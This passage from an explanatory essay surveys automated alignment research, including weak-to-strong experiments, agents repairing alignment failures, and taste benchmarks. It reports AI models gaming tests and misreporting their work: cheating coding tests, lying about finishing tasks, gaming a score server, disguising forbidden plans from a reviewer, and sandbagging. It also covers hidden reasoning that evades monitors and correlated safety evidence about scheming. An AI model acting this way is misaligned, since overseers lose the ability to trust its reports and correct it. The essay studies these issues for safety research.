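They trace this to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus meets only the first condition, since nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like but people are good at recognising one. Deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much smarter one may meet both, because people may all get it wrong in the same way. Choosing research directions is another such task. Even work that looks well defined contains these judgements. For example, an agent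 searching for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

Human scientists make the same kind of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists could correct the error because later experiments exposed it, but an alignment error might only come to light after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

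Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to catch than a person's. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The volume of AI-produced research could make reviewers hurry, and some of that research might rest on arguments that no person can follow. Because agents share weights and training data, many of them may make the same mistake.

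These are mostly arguments rather than measurements. Developers can also run the same AI agent thousands of times on problems with known answers, which they can't do with a human researcher. Bowkis and colleagues don't weigh this advantage against these arguments.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognise a false claim of success. The figures are good evidence that models misreport their work when they can't do it, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would be fooled on a task where nobody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current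 errors are relatively easy to catch.

### Ten reassuring studies

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is false, they may all be misleading.

The following numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from their paper. Suppose the chance that a new AI is scheming is 20% before anyone studies it. Ten studies then all give reassuring results. Each had a probability of 0.8 of doing so if the AI is safe, and 0.4 if it is scheming. The odds of scheming start at 1 to 4, and each independent reassuring study halves them:

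1/4 × (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ = 1/4,096

The chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that in this case they would all reassure whether or not the AI is scheming. The probability of ten reassuring results is then:

If the AI is scheming: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

If the AI is safe: 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.197

Combining these with the original 20% gives:

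(0.2 × 0.100) / (0.2 × 0.100 + 0.8 × 0.197) ≈ 11%

This is more than 400 times the first estimate, though both use the same ten results. Even if the AI is safe, ten independent studies would all be reassuring only about 11% of the time, so their unanimity raises the chance that the shared assumption is false from 10% to about 56%. Ten more reassuring studies of the same kind would raise the chance of scheming from 11% to about 18%. A single reassuring study that did not depend on the assumption would lower it from 11% to about 6%.

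In this example the researchers know about the assumption and can quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about connections that nobody has noticed or that appear suddenly. If a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail together.

To simplify the problem, an AI could pick out a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve the problem either. In debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim and a person judges a crucial step of the argument. This suits a chain of logical deductions, where one bad step breaks the chain, but existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain findings that may share a flaw. Developers could instead rely on generalisation from easier tasks, but they would need a way to judge the hard task to confirm that it had worked.

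Researchers can already test some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on tasks that only an expert can judge, then having experts score the results. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also using AI, tries to find them.

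## Anthropic's case and its experiments, 2023 to 2026

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and in 2026 researchers there ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's team never reached. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, described three possibilities. Existing methods such as RLHF might be nearly enough. Alignment might be achievable but take a great deal of scientific work. Or it might be impossible to control an AI much more capable than people, in which case nobody should build one. Anthropic didn't know which was true and planned research for all three. Two of its researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the progress of 2025.

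### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

Looking back on that year in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and he had worried that this would produce deceptive models with goals of their own. Some early results looked bad. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. But Anthropic's newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Simple fixes worked surprisingly well. Leike considers these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

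He argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They will be able to read its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that last claim and still reject the plan, because they doubt that people could work it out.

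Leike concedes that nobody knows how to align models whose actions people can't understand. His team spent much of 2025 trying to apply scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and he doesn't really know why. Automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task too, but he argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, so AI can start there. If it lacks research taste (a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing), it could try a great many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments.

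He adds that decisions about taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. But he told Filan in 2023 that the work people still do limits the whole process. More experiments would give people more results to judge.

His colleague Evan Hubinger was more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agreed that current models are mostly well aligned but thought developers had not yet met the hard parts of the problem. People can still check what today's models do by reading it. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, and often wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Hubinger worried most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25% chance that this kind of training would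 cause a catastrophic alignment problem. Almost two years later he thought companies had barely begun it, so the good audit results were little evidence about its risks.

Hubinger called automating alignment research "a very good plan" but gave four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts themselves:

- Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive.
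- Developers may have to solve some of those problems to align the automated researcher.
- People who have not worked on the hard problems won't know what to ask of the AI or how well it is doing.
- A race between companies may leave too little time to hand everything over at the end.

### Performance gap recovered

Anthropic's first large experiment used weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgements. The strong model may copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it may already have learned enough about the task to infer the intended behaviour from those judgements and outperform the weaker model.

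Burns and colleagues, on OpenAI's Superalignment team, introduced a measure of this in 2023 called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's own score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% has recovered about a quarter of the gap, and one that gets 79.4% has recovered nearly all of it:

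(64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.23

(79.4 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.97

Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR, so they pick tasks that people can already grade. They could not calculate it for a superhuman AI doing work that nobody can grade, so they would have to trust a method because it had scored well on other tasks.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, about an eighth of its size. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. The agents devised their own methods, ran experiments, shared code and findings, and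 sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had much more working time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only 112 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and keep whatever raised the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set therefore worked more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The true improvement is probably smaller than the jump from 0.23 to 0.97.

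Results on new tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They had tested only one idea and thought their implementation might be at fault, but they concluded that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

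Some agents cheated by finding patterns in the data that gave away answers without the teacher's help, keeping the luckiest of many runs, or using the scoring system to recover answers it was meant to hide. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the cheating they detected, but when they blocked some tricks, the agents found others. A standard check for such shortcuts is to test methods on questions that differ from the training data. In this check, the mathematics questions came from another source and the coding questions were harder ones from the same source. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still did well, so the check failed to expose them.

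The experiment somewhat supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But results on this problem could be scored, and people could still understand the methods. The researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

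Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution would help with tasks that have no score. For example, people could train an AI on their imperfect judgements of research plans, and it would learn to judge plans better than they do. Carlsmith had similarly hoped in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automated empirical work would improve the ways of checking other research. A method that works on chat data but does not measurably improve a production model is not yet a general solution.

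### Ten alignment failures

Other experiments had agents repair models directly. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures with little human help. That August Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a larger system on ten failures. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the system worked as follows:

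1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks.
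5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, compared with 60% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

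The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with deception at 82%. Each failure had about 150 scored methods on average, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how much of the gap the best method closes. For example, if 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and random measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would appear to close about 63%.

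Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using tests the agents had not optimised for. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. This is the most convincing result because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

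#### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the model's safety score without damaging its other abilities. A researcher might have fixed this after seeing one result. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of fast trial and error. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

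Agents that started from a human idea scored no higher than agents that chose their own direction, but both groups had read the human literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, retraining a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents were mainly refining techniques that people had already invented, which is useful but is weak evidence that they could come up with an idea the field lacks.

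#### Cheating and the monitor

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the paper reports as winners came from cheating.

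The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 did the final check, and because the researchers were also Opus 4.8, it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. That may not last. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that companies can rely less and less on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's newest model could manipulate its written reasoning or do some complex tasks without writing any.

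#### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues then tried a small version of bootstrapping. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

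This is the closest of these experiments to what Leike proposed in 2022, and the result is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement persists after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects the worst problems. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to address much more than these ten failures.

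The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized". The main numbers stayed the same, but the wording became more careful. The later version described methods as "largely preserving" a model's general capability rather than "preserving" it, and its abstract called the human methods "one-shot". The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later one refers to "pre-specified benchmarks", which is compatible with fallible humans choosing them.

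### Who chooses the metric

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become the design of tests that agents can optimise for without gaming them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, helps to place that job. He distinguishes three types of work:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments once someone has decided what to aim for.
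- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- **Direct alignment work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

The April experiment automated empirical research, and the August one combined it with direct work. Cotton-Barratt classes the design of metrics as conceptual research, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. He expects companies to automate empirical alignment research anyway, because it needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research. He therefore sees little reason to speed it up, and more reason to work on specifying what the agents should measure.

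*TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests that AI is still poor at part of this conceptual work. Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude, then tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would be right 77% of the time.

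The experts had trouble too, and their first judgements agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident in. The 77% comes from further narrowing the set to pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right. A model trained to do well on it could learn their shared mistakes.

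AI does much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine learning problems, including making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or person being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used that computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

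Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have risen more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. They left out the choice of problem, which they also count as part of research taste. The results are good evidence that AI can choose experiments well once people have supplied a reliable score, but TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose the score.

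*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. The benchmark would show which tasks people can delegate to which models, and free researchers to design new metrics and work out what might go wrong. It could also help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI had recently caught its GPT-6 Astra model sandbagging on safety research tasks. People would still have to decide which of the benchmark's scores were worth raising.

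Meanwhile, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's new target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects that such a system could also do alignment research, which had been the Superalignment team's specific aim.

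OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required people to step in at least once. OpenAI warned that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities.
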